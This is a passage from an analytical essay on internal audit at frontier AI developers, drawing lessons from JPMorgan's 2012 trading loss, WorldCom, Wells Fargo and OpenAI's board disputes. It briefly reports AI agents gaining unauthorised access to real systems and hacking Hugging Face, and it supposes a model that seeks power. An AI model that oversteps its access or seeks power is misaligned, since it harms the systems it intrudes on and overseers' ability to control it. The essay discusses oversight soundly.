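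The bank's task force and the Senate subcommittee agree on most of the technical failures but differ more on motives and responsibility. The bank denied that it had changed the model to let the traders take more risk, but the subcommittee found clear evidence that the traders had pushed for quick approval to end the breach. Fortune (2013) pointed out that the bank's report put much of the blame on junior staff and on executives who had already left. The emails support the subcommittee's account.

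### What internal audit could have caught

Regulators also found fault with the bank's internal auditors. The OCC (2013) concluded that their procedures for the investment office's credit derivatives trading "were not effective". According to American Banker, the Federal Reserve found deficiencies in the auditors' assessment of the office's controls and in how senior management raised problems with the board. The Treasury's inspector general found in *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* that a stronger and earlier response to these and other weaknesses might have limited the losses.

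The bank's reviewers had already recognised that the spreadsheets were risky, but nobody made sure that the investment office replaced them. Even without finding the faulty formula, an auditor who compared the reviewers' demands with what the office had done would have found a model in use with known weaknesses and no deadline for fixing them.

Timing would have been a bigger problem, because the portfolio tripled within three months and an annual audit would probably have come too late. The subcommittee recommended investigating models that substantially lower risk estimates. A board could likewise require a rapid audit whenever a new model greatly reduces the reported risk, especially if the team that benefits has just broken a limit.

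The case also shows that a bank can have separate developers, validators and auditors on paper and still fail. It does not show how often the arrangement works, because Senate inquiries rarely examine bad models that validators stopped.

### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, effective challenge and the rule that internal audit generally does not repeat the validators' work. It is shorter and less demanding in several ways:

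| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Warns that they are particularly prone to model risk | Does not count simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet as a model |
| Use before validation | Accepts it where validation is not feasible, for example for lack of data | Also accepts it for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Regular review | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model and its use |
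| Internal audit | Should assess the whole framework | Generally assesses it, where internal audit is part of the bank's arrangement |

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

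JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model, because it relied on statistical theory. But the clause about urgent business needs could cause trouble in a similar case, because traders who have just exceeded a limit will nearly always think they need a new model urgently.

The 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to choose controls for these systems under their general risk management. Other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, remain covered. The OCC announced that the regulators would soon request information on how banks use AI, including generative AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

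Supporters of internal audit at AI developers therefore cannot claim that US bank regulators already expect it for generative models, but they can point out that after fifteen years of experience, regulators kept the division between building, validating and auditing models while relaxing much else.

### The same roles at an AI developer

A bank's risk model is more like a dangerous-capability evaluation than an AI model. Both the risk model and the evaluation produce a number that managers use to judge how much risk they are taking. The AI model corresponds to the traders' portfolio, since each is the source of potential harm, and the capability threshold corresponds to the value-at-risk (VaR) limit.

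| Role in a bank | JPMorgan in 2012 | Counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, who uses the risk model and answers for it | The investment office | The team that wants to use or release the AI model |
| Developer of the risk model | Patrick Hagan | The team that designs and runs the evaluations |
| Validator | The Model Review Group | Specialists who did not design the evaluation, from another team or outside the company |
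| Risk control staff | The investment office's risk managers | Staff who monitor the thresholds and can withhold access |
| Senior management | Jamie Dimon and John Hogan, who raised the limit | The executive who signs off on the results |
| Internal audit | The bank's internal auditors | The internal audit function |

In the earlier example, a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks. Suppose a new model scores 24%. The team that wants to release it argues that some solutions had leaked onto the internet, so the model may have memorised them. The evaluation team writes new tasks, and the model scores 12% on them.

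The new test may well be better, as JPMorgan's new VaR model might have been. The validators should run both tests on several older models to find out why the scores differ. If the older models also score about half as much on the new test, the new tasks may be harder, and the developer should consider lowering the threshold to about 10%. The new model would then still need the stronger safeguards. If the older models score the same on both tests, leaked solutions become a more likely explanation for the new model's 24%.

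The internal auditors would check whether the validators made this comparison before the executive signed, whether the validators answered to the release team, and what happened to their objections. They could also look at past changes to the tests because, according to the FDIC's text, people who use a risk model are less likely to challenge a result that favours them. If the developer had questioned ten tests after a model exceeded a threshold and none after a model passed, the auditors should report this even if each change seemed reasonable.

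A developer might have nobody acting as a validator, because the people who write an evaluation may also be the only ones who judge its quality. If technically skilled internal auditors did the validation, they would end up auditing their own work, so the developer would need separate validators.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank's list of risk models should have a separate entry for any variation of a model that needs its own validation. An AI developer could list its evaluations the same way and record which version of a test produced each score. Otherwise, an executive may compare a score of 12% this year with 24% last year without knowing that the tasks have changed.

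### Where the comparison is weak

Banks can often find out quickly whether a risk model is wrong, because they can compare its predictions with actual profits and losses every trading day. Suppose daily profits and losses follow a normal distribution, and a faulty model reports only half of the correct 95% value at risk (VaR). Losses would then exceed the reported figure on about 20% of days instead of 5%, and the error would be easy to detect after a few months.

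AI developers have no daily outcome data against which to check their estimates of how much a model could help someone build a bioweapon. An evaluation could understate this danger for years without any event proving it wrong. This is the most serious weakness of the comparison with banks, because it affects the quality of the validation itself.

However, banks face the same difficulty with extreme losses. Under a US rule that took effect in 2013, the yearly measure behind the $6.3 billion warning is the loss that a bank should exceed in only one year out of a thousand. No bank can observe enough years to test such an estimate. Hagan himself called it "madness" to hope that the model was valid for such rare events.

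The 2011 guidance advises banks that lack outcome data to pay more attention to a model's limitations, explain them to senior management and use other controls to make up for the uncertainty. They can also compare the model's estimates with those of another model. AI developers can do all of this. They also get some feedback on less extreme questions, for example when outside testers get past a safeguard that the developer's own evaluation rated as strong. Anthropic used outcomes in a similar way when it raised its estimate of alignment risk after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

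Large US banks also have government examiners who monitor them all year, and AI developers do not. An examiner can demand documents and order a bank to fix its controls, as the OCC did at JPMorgan after the loss. Examiners were less useful before the loss. The bank sent the OCC copies of internal emails about the new VaR model, but the OCC asked no questions when the bank approved the model. The subcommittee found that the risk management failures came to light more or less by chance, when the media noticed the trades.

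Banks have a legal duty to operate safely. In November 2012, the OCC called JPMorgan's management of VaR models an "unsafe and unsound banking practice". By contrast, an AI developer that ignores its validators may break only its own policy. This difference affects whether a company will act on an audit more than whether auditors can do the work.

The losses also differ in kind. JPMorgan, with $2.4 trillion in assets, could absorb a $6.2 billion loss. A bank that distrusts a risk model can hold extra capital in case the model is wrong, but no amount of money an AI developer sets aside could undo a pandemic. The nearest equivalent is to apply stronger safeguards than the evaluation score requires. Developers should also be much more reluctant to use an unvalidated evaluation than banks are to use an unvalidated risk model, however urgent the release seems.

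Despite these differences, auditors can still examine how a company validates its tests. When JPMorgan approved its new model, an auditor could already have learned from the records that nobody had compared it with the old one, that its creator would operate it and that the repairs had no deadline. The auditor would not have needed trading results, an examiner or a new law to find these problems. Such checks would also make sense if lives were at stake instead of money. At an AI developer, auditors can ask who reviewed an evaluation, what they objected to and what changed before the executive relied on it.

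This reply shows that the audit is possible, but not that a company without examiners or a legal duty will act on the findings. Validators who seldom learn whether they were right may also share a mistaken assumption, and an audit of their procedures would not reveal it. Developers could reduce this problem by having validators predict results that will soon be known, such as how many of ten safeguards an outside team will defeat. The auditors could then check the validators' predictions against the results, much as a bank checks its VaR model against each day's losses.

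## Checking what the board is told

A carefully validated evaluation does not help the board if executives misreport the result or never mention it. Part-time directors depend on executives for most of what they know about safety. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 that the company's structure relied on its leadership to keep the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

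Even a committee with strong powers can still depend on leadership for its information. OpenAI's safety committee can delay a release, but according to *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*, the company planned in 2024 to have its leadership brief the committee on safety evaluations. If the committee hears only from leadership, it will seldom learn of a reason to stop a model unless leadership volunteers it.

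### Two reports on the same risk

Suppose the chief risk officer tells the board that the risk of someone stealing the company's best model is low because only 40 people can copy its weights. The chief audit executive then reports that 65 accounts have this access, including 12 that belong to contractors who have left. The auditors have shown that the risk officer based the estimate on a wrong number, although they have not estimated the risk themselves. The directors should not rely on the estimate until the risk officer has redone it.

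A risk report can be reliable and still contain bad news. If the risk officer reports that the risk of theft is high and the auditors find the estimate sound, they might rate the report "satisfactory" in their audit report. A director who sees only that word might think that the risk itself is satisfactory, so the auditors should spell out what they checked.

Auditors can catch false statements by checking each claim in the board's papers against the company's records, but to catch omissions they have to start from the records and look for what the papers leave out. If the incident log shows 14 serious incidents in a quarter and the board's papers mention nine, the auditors should ask about the other five. They also need to read the minutes, and ideally attend board meetings, because executives can tell the board things that aren't in the papers.

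### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was reinstated within days. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The four directors who made the decision were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo.

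Toner gave examples in a May 2024 podcast, which the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* reproduces. She said that the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, gives two more examples. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

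More evidence came out in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner repeated her account of the ChatGPT launch under oath, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. That allegation concerns what Altman told an executive, but a board of directors would want to know about it.

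Altman testified that he disagreed with witnesses who depicted him as dishonest, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. He has also said that he did not benefit from the Startup Fund. Sutskever had accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a memo to the board, but later said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati said Altman had at times deceived her, but that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. Musk's case was that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the board.

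After the dismissal, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

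OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), so outsiders cannot tell what the firm concluded about each allegation. Toner and McCauley replied that they had told the investigators that deception and "resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024).

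WilmerHale's finding about safety is compatible with Toner's complaint, because a director can lose trust in a chief executive over a false statement about a safety review without believing the product is dangerous.

### What an internal auditor could have found

Schuett writes that it is difficult to tell what, if anything, an internal audit function would have changed at OpenAI. The later testimony allows a slightly more specific answer. The table assumes that the allegations are true and that auditors had examined the relevant area, which a small team might well not have done.

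| Alleged omission or false statement | Would an auditor have found it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund | Very likely | Compare his declared interests with the fund's ownership records |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements reported as approved, when only one was | Likely | Compare the safety committee's decisions with the board's minutes |
| Inaccurate information about safety processes | Likely | Test whether each process worked as the board had heard |
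| Legal clearance to skip the safety board | Likely | Ask the legal team whether it gave the clearance |
| Microsoft's test in India | Uncertain | Ask Microsoft for its records, if the contract allows this |
| The launch of ChatGPT | Unlikely before the launch | Check whether any rule required management to tell the board |

The Startup Fund would have been the easiest to find, but it has the least to do with safety. Most of the other checks depend more on access to the right documents than on knowledge of machine learning. In the India case, the auditors would also have had to establish when Altman learned of the test, because he could not have reported it before then. With ChatGPT, auditors working from an annual plan might have been as surprised by the release as the directors were. But if no rule required management to tell the board about releases, the auditors could have reported that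 gap before the release.

Auditors could also have helped the board see a pattern. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman could always offer "some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" and that the directors took years to conclude that they could not believe him. An auditor would have checked each explanation and kept a list of those that were wrong.

The auditors might have helped most by investigating the allegations before the board voted. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, one or more of the independent directors asked Sutskever to collect supporting screenshots. He was an executive with a grievance against the chief executive, and much of his evidence was second-hand. The blog post *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025) says that Murati supplied all the screenshots about a dispute between Altman and another executive, Jason Kwon, over GPT-4 Turbo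 and the safety board, and that Sutskever never spoke to Kwon. Sutskever called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

An auditor could have interviewed Kwon, obtained the original messages and asked Altman for his side. This might have confirmed some of the allegations and cleared Altman of others. It would also have given the directors findings to show when Murati and other executives demanded that they explain the dismissal within 30 minutes or resign. But nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and a well-documented case might not have changed their minds.

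### How far a clean audit should reassure the board

Suppose a safeguard has a 10% chance of being deficient. Management always reports it as sound when it is sound, and does the same 95% of the time when it is deficient. The managers need not be lying, because they may not know about the problem.

Out of 10,000 such safeguards, 1,000 would be deficient. Management would report 950 of these as sound, along with all 9,000 good ones. A director who reads a favourable report should therefore still think there is a 9.5% chance (950 out of 9,950) that the safeguard is deficient.

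Now suppose auditors detect 70% of deficiencies and wrongly raise the alarm about 5% of good safeguards. Of the safeguards that management reported as sound, they would clear 285 deficient ones and 8,550 good ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a deficiency after a favourable report and a clean audit is:

(0.10 × 0.95 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 1 × 0.95) ≈ 3.2%

If management has captured the auditors and they detect only 10% of deficiencies, the chance stays at 9.1%.

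| What the board has received | Deficient | Sound | Chance of a deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| A favourable report from management | 950 | 9,000 | 9.5% |
| The same report and a clean audit that detects 70% | 285 | 8,550 | 3.2% |
| The same report and a clean audit that detects 10% | 855 | 8,550 | 9.1% |

A captured auditor can be worse than no auditor, because directors may not be able to tell its clean audit from an independent auditor's. If directors think the risk is 3.2% when it is 9.1%, they may approve a release they would otherwise have questioned.

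Even a good audit leaves considerable risk. To bring the chance of a deficiency below 1%, the auditors would have to detect about 91% of deficiencies. Among safeguards that management called sound, auditors who detect 70% of deficiencies would raise 665 correct alarms and 450 false ones. An alarm would therefore have a 60% chance of being correct, which is easily enough to delay a release while someone investigates.

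The calculation assumes that the auditors are as likely to catch the deficiencies management missed or hid as any others. If they only reread management's evidence, they will tend to miss the same ones, and a clean audit will add much less assurance. Nobody knows the detection rate at an AI developer, but directors can estimate it roughly by tracking how often serious problems turn up later in areas the auditors cleared.

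### What a report to the board should contain

A director may have an hour to read about safety before a meeting. The report should therefore begin with what the auditors concluded and what they want the board to decide, with the detailed evidence in an appendix. For the audit of the sign-off rule, a summary in June might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Opinion | The rule does not reliably keep unapproved models out of use. Staff used two of eleven models without approval. |
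| Limits of the audit | The auditors did not assess the quality of the evaluations, or examine models running on a partner's servers. |
| Disagreement with management | The head of research thinks that approval of a model also covers fine-tuned versions. The auditors disagree, because fine-tuning can change what a model is able to do. |
| Overdue actions | Management promised that software would block unsigned models by 31 March. The work is ten weeks late, and management has moved the deadline twice. |
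| Risks accepted by executives | The chief executive has let automated agents keep their current access until September, because removing it would delay research. |
| Accuracy of management's reports | In March, management told the board that every model had its approval. This was wrong. |

The auditors should state in their opinion whether they are giving limited or reasonable assurance. Stating the limits of that assurance matters most when the opinion is favourable, because directors may otherwise assume that the auditors checked everything. If someone refused the auditors access to records, they should report who refused and why.

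Management should be able to explain its side of a disagreement in its own words, because it will sometimes be right and directors can judge better if they see both arguments. OpenAI's board would have benefited from such an exchange before it dismissed Altman.

The auditors should always give the original deadline for overdue actions. If management can replace it with a new one, an action may never appear late.

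Executives have to accept some risks, since removing all of them would stop the company's work. For each serious risk, the report should name the executive who accepted it, explain why and give the date when the decision expires, so that the board can overrule it. This is especially important when the people who could be harmed are outside the company and had no say in the decision.

### If the board ignores the report, or a court reads it

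An audit changes nothing if the directors would approve the release whatever it found. Auditors cannot force a board to act, but they can ask it to record a decision on each serious finding, so that the directors have to put their names to any choice to do nothing. The board can order a repair, accept the risk and give reasons, or ask for more evidence.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the OpenAI trial that a board cannot accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely telling others that it did not need one, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume the facts they hoped to prove. His principle is still sound, because the next model released that way might not be safe. But the public would seldom find out that a board had ignored its auditors. Ellen Aprill, the specialist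 in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed, because companies do not have to publish much.

Company lawyers may worry that if a model causes harm, the victims could use an old audit report to argue that the company knew about the weakness. Schuett expects some executives to oppose internal audit because they fear auditors will find flaws in their work, especially if they can be held personally liable.

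However, avoiding formal reports would not keep a company's problems out of court. At the OpenAI trial, the evidence included Sutskever's memo and text messages between Altman and Murati. An audit report would at least have set out the evidence carefully and included management's reply. A company can have its lawyers direct an especially sensitive investigation, which may keep some communications confidential. But if it did this with every audit, lawyers who answer to management could decide what the board reads.

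Much of the legal danger comes from findings that nobody acts on. A report of a weakness in March, followed by evidence in June that the repair works, could help the company defend itself. If the weakness is still there a year later, the directors can hardly claim they did not know about it, so they have a selfish reason to read the report and act on it.

It also gives directors a reason not to want bad news in writing. They might ask to hear it orally, or auditors might call a broken safeguard an "opportunity for improvement". The audit committee should insist on a written report of every serious finding, and the auditors should report only what they found and leave questions of legal liability to the lawyers.

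## When internal auditors confront senior management

A written report helps the board only if the auditors can finish it. An executive with something to hide can narrow an audit, delay it or intimidate the auditors. The finance chief of the American telephone company WorldCom tried all three, but his internal auditors still exposed one of the largest accounting frauds in history in 2002.

### How WorldCom's auditors found the fraud

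WorldCom's biggest expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data. In 2001 and early 2002, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had staff record billions of dollars of line costs as capital assets, as if the company had bought equipment. This raised profit because a company deducts an expense in full immediately but spreads the cost of an asset over the asset's life. Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion and costs of $9 billion. If it wrongly records $1 billion of the costs as an asset that lasts ten years, its profit for the year rises from $1 billion to $1.9 billion.

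*Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) identified more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries at WorldCom between 1999 and 2002. The three investigators had joined the company's board after the fraud came out. They could not interview Sullivan, David Myers (the controller) or Bernard Ebbers (the former chief executive), so their account of who ordered what is incomplete.

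The internal audit unit, headed by Cynthia Cooper, was in a poor position to catch any of this. It reported to Sullivan in most respects. It mainly did operational audits, which examine how well a company runs its business, and left auditing the accounts to the external auditor, Arthur Andersen. One employee said the unit also wanted to avoid digging in Sullivan's "backyard". It had one auditor for every 3,111 employees, compared with one for every 1,639 at other telecommunications companies.

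The auditors came close to finding the entries in late 2001, when they audited capital spending. Sullivan had told Myers beforehand that he did not want a comprehensive audit. In December, the auditors received a chart showing that "Corporate" had spent $2.3 billion on capital items in nine months, about a third of the company's total. The group that ran the entire telephone network had spent only $2.9 billion. Glyn Smith, a manager on Cooper's team, asked what the corporate projects were, but Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he got. In their final report, the auditors put corporate spending at $174 million and added in a footnote that this excluded line costs. Line costs should not have been in the capital spending figures at all, but the auditors did not recognise the footnote as an important clue.

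By May 2002, Ebbers had resigned and KPMG had replaced Andersen. Cooper moved up a follow-up audit and expanded it to cover the accounting. Witnesses gave different reasons for this, and Sullivan may have made her suspicious. During another audit, he had screamed at her that she might know how to run an audit but did not know how to run a business.

On 29 May, a finance employee told the auditors about entries for "prepaid capacity" of roughly $800 million a quarter, which he said he did not understand. Myers emailed Cooper to ask what there was to audit, since the company was spending almost nothing. About a week later, Sullivan told Cooper that the entries were line costs. He asked her to wait until the third quarter and then audit only the second quarter's figures, because management had some things to "clean up" in a planned restructuring. He later proposed writing off the prepaid capacity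 in that restructuring, so a few months' delay might have let him conceal the problem.

Cooper ignored the request. On about 12 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom*, she took the matter to Max Bobbitt, the chair of the audit committee, who asked KPMG to investigate. Gene Morse, another member of her team, got into the computerised accounts and quickly found the first entry, because it was a very large, round number.

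On 17 June, Cooper and Smith went to see the accountant who had made an entry. She did not know what it was for and suggested they ask her superiors. The director of general accounting sent them on to Myers, who admitted that he had no support for the entries and would not create any.

Sullivan then asked Bobbitt to wait a few days before telling the audit committee. Bobbitt refused, and the committee met on 20 June. Some of the non-accountants there found Sullivan's explanation reasonable, and some thought KPMG did not understand the industry. Sullivan had until the following Monday to produce evidence. That day KPMG rejected his theory, Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts, and the company decided to remove him. On 25 June, WorldCom announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion of line costs into assets. It filed for bankruptcy within a month.

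### What the auditors could not have done alone

Finding the entries took little skill once the auditors could see the accounts. Robert Pierson, who worked in operations, found them within minutes when he got full access for a different project. Andersen had repeatedly asked for access to the same ledger, but WorldCom's staff had refused. An internal auditor with unrestricted access to records can therefore be more useful than a better-known firm without it.

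The audit committee also gave Cooper some protection. Management needed its agreement to dismiss the head of internal audit, so Sullivan could not properly have removed her on his own. But this would have meant little if the chair had sided with Sullivan. The committee had met for only three to five hours a year, and its members knew Sullivan mainly as the person who explained the accounts to them. The outcome also depended on Cooper's persistence and Bobbitt's refusal to wait, which no charter could have guaranteed.

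They were also lucky with the timing, because the domineering chief executive had just left and KPMG had no earlier opinion on the accounts to defend.

Beresford and colleagues identify four structural weaknesses: the reporting line to Sullivan, the lack of financial audits, the committee's limited role and the shortage of staff. The lack of financial audits may have mattered most. The auditors found serious problems in two of their first financial audits. After the fraud came out, the company said it was doubling the unit's size, adding financial accounting to its work and changing its reporting line, according to Channel Futures' *WorldCom's Fraud*.

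The false entries began in 1999 and continued for about three years before anyone stopped them, so the case does not show that brave auditors can make up for a bad structure.

### Wells Fargo's auditors had the right reporting line

Unlike Cooper, Wells Fargo's chief auditor David Julian reported directly to the chair of the board's audit committee. His unit's charter required it to check that pay schemes encouraged good behaviour and that employees obeyed the law. Yet thousands of employees, under pressure to meet unreasonable sales goals, opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. The scandal became public in September 2016.

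The auditors had several warnings. In 2013, the bank's head of investigations told them that sales misconduct was his greatest concern, and the Los Angeles Times published two articles about it. Julian read them and raised the matter with a committee of senior managers. From 2014 to 2016, that committee's quarterly reports nearly always listed sales practices among the bank's five highest risks.

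According to the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), the auditors nevertheless did not test the controls on opening accounts in branches in any of those three years. In 2014 they examined telephone and online sales. They also audited incentive pay but did not assess whether the sales goals were reasonable. In 2015 they planned an audit of account opening that would have covered sales practices in branches, but they dropped that part in October.

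Julian testified that he did not learn of this until March 2016. He had told the audit committee in November 2015 and February 2016 that the audit would focus on "account opening and sales practices". The directors therefore had reason to believe that someone was testing one of the bank's biggest risks, but nobody was. When the scandal broke, Julian wrote to a colleague that he would like to say the auditors had tested for such activity, but "I don't think we did".

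Julian argued that his unit was right to use business monitoring instead of testing controls, because the bank was changing them. Business monitoring means following how the risks in a business area develop. The OCC accepted that monitoring can be appropriate while controls are changing, but not that it can replace years of testing. The OCC's view is better, because an AI developer that rebuilds its safeguards every few months could otherwise postpone its audits indefinitely.

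A simple test might have been enough. Suppose customers had not authorised 2% of the new accounts at branches. If the auditors had asked 149 randomly chosen customers with new accounts whether they had authorised them, they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one who had not. The test depends on customers remembering correctly, but it requires no knowledge of banking.

In January 2020, the OCC brought cases against Julian and Paul McLinko, who was responsible for auditing the retail bank. After a 38-day hearing, an administrative judge faulted Julian in the OCC's *Recommended Decision* (2022) for failing to identify the root cause of the misconduct in time. On 14 January 2025, the head of the OCC fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. He found that both had recklessly failed to plan adequate audits and to escalate the problem, and that McLinko had not stayed independent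 of the business he audited.

Both men had argued that their conduct should be judged by the IIA's professional standards and that their experts had shown they met those standards. The OCC replied that the standards were only a baseline for auditors at a heavily regulated bank. A frontier developer's board should not treat meeting them as proof of adequate audits either.

Julian and McLinko appealed to a federal court, but the case ended in settlements, which the OCC (2025) announced in April 2025. Julian paid $100,000 and McLinko $50,000, and both accepted orders governing their future conduct. The OCC's findings are detailed, but the agency both brought and decided the case, and no court has ruled on those findings.

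Julian has disputed the OCC's account. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he says the agency left out testimony and documents about his auditors' work on sales quality.

Some people in the profession also thought the case was unfair, because auditors cannot dismiss misbehaving staff or force a chief executive to act. Radical Compliance's *Fines Cut for Ex-Wells Fargo Execs* expresses sympathy for this argument but points out that Julian had received many direct warnings. The argument would be a good defence for an auditor who had tested the branches, reported the results and seen the board ignore them, but it does not explain why the auditors left the branches out.

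The two cases suggest that a direct line to the board is valuable but does not ensure that auditors have anything important to report. To prevent what happened at Wells Fargo, an audit committee can require auditors to get its approval before dropping a high-risk subject from an audit already under way. For example, auditors at an AI developer might promise to check who uses unreleased models, then leave out automated agents because engineers are rebuilding the access system. The directors should hear about this before the audit ends.

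### Requests to change, narrow or delay an audit

Sullivan's behaviour was extreme, but Schuett notes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Some requests to change a finding are legitimate, however, because auditors make mistakes and management should be able to correct them.

An audit committee needs to know what changed in a report to tell a correction from interference. The auditors could keep every draft that management has seen and record who asked for each change and what evidence they gave. If a research lead shows that two of the eleven models in a finding never ran inside the company, the auditors should correct the number. If the lead only asks them to replace "failed" with "needs improvement", the committee should be able to see that request too.

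Keeping drafts would not have helped much at WorldCom, where Sullivan tried to influence the audit before there was a finding to soften. The committee should therefore also hear about requests to narrow or postpone an audit. Executives sometimes have good reasons for these requests too, such as a security incident that occupies the whole team. A fixed limit on how long they can delay an audit without the committee's consent, for example two weeks, would allow for such cases without letting an executive stall until the evidence is gone.

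### Internal audit as a channel for whistleblowers

Dozens of WorldCom employees could have told the internal auditors about the capitalised line costs. Staff in three accounting groups had known about them for some time. Some refused to make the entries, and one executive who received a report without the latest adjustment emailed Myers, "Where do I sign my confession?" But apparently nobody took their concerns about the accounts to internal audit before April 2002, so the auditors had to discover the capitalised costs on their own.

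The reporting line was an important reason staff did not tip off the auditors. They knew, or had read on the company's internal website, that the auditors reported to Sullivan. One employee thought that going to them would put his job at risk. Another made an allocation he had doubts about because he feared that losing his job would endanger his immigration status. A tip in the middle of 2001 might have exposed the capitalised costs a year earlier.

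Schuett proposes that internal auditors at frontier AI developers serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer sees early signs that a model is seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who are independent of the research lead and can take the matter to the board. They could also advise the engineer on how to protect themselves.

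An in-house channel is especially useful when the information is dangerous. An engineer who finds an easy way to get instructions for a biological weapon from a model should not have to choose between staying silent and describing it to a journalist. Internal auditors could examine the evidence on the company's systems. They could also act during development, before outsiders know the model exists.

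Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit, and there are reasons to doubt that it would work. The auditors are employees. They can promise not to pass on a name, but they cannot stop the company from working out who spoke. If only four people know about a suspicious test result and the auditors ask for it the morning after one of them reports it, the research lead can narrow the source to those four. The auditors could hide the source by requesting the results of thirty tests, but this may take too long if a release is a few days away.

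Wells Fargo shows that an internal ethics line can achieve little even when staff use it. In August 2013, Julian received a presentation showing that the retail bank had the most ethics-line reports per 1,000 employees, and that most of them concerned sales practices. The auditors already had enough reports and needed to act on them.

A developer could reduce this risk by having the chief audit executive give the audit committee a list of all safety concerns, including those the auditors consider unfounded, with the date of each and what happened next. Staff also need a way to reach the committee's chair directly. Otherwise, someone who thinks the auditors have ignored a danger would have to report this to the auditors.

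### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers denied this and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, presents the critics' case. One of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The third, Jasmine Wang, said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an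 IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

Koch also objects to the timing. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies committed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The timing makes the dismissals look bad, but it does not show that the company's stated reason was false, because a company can welcome outside evaluators and still have rules about what its staff may tell them. According to Koch, however, OpenAI repeated its accusation without further evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether the researchers broke such a rule.

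An internal auditor with access to the records could settle some of this. Email logs would show when Wang opened the message and when she reported it. The auditor could compare what Korbak sent to the evaluator with his written instructions, and check whether the company had dismissed other employees for similar conduct. If five others had shared the same kind of material with a business partner and kept their jobs, the board should ask why the company dismissed the safety researchers. The auditor could report these facts to the board without publishing the sensitive information.

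The dispute supports arguments both for and against an in-house channel. If OpenAI's account is right, safety staff need a secure place to take sensitive concerns, and internal audit could provide one. If the researchers are right, the company dismissed people for doing their jobs, and their former colleagues may reasonably doubt that it would treat an internal complaint any better. Those colleagues will want more than a promise of confidentiality, so the board could also require the audit committee's consent before the company dismisses anyone who has raised a safety concern in the past year.

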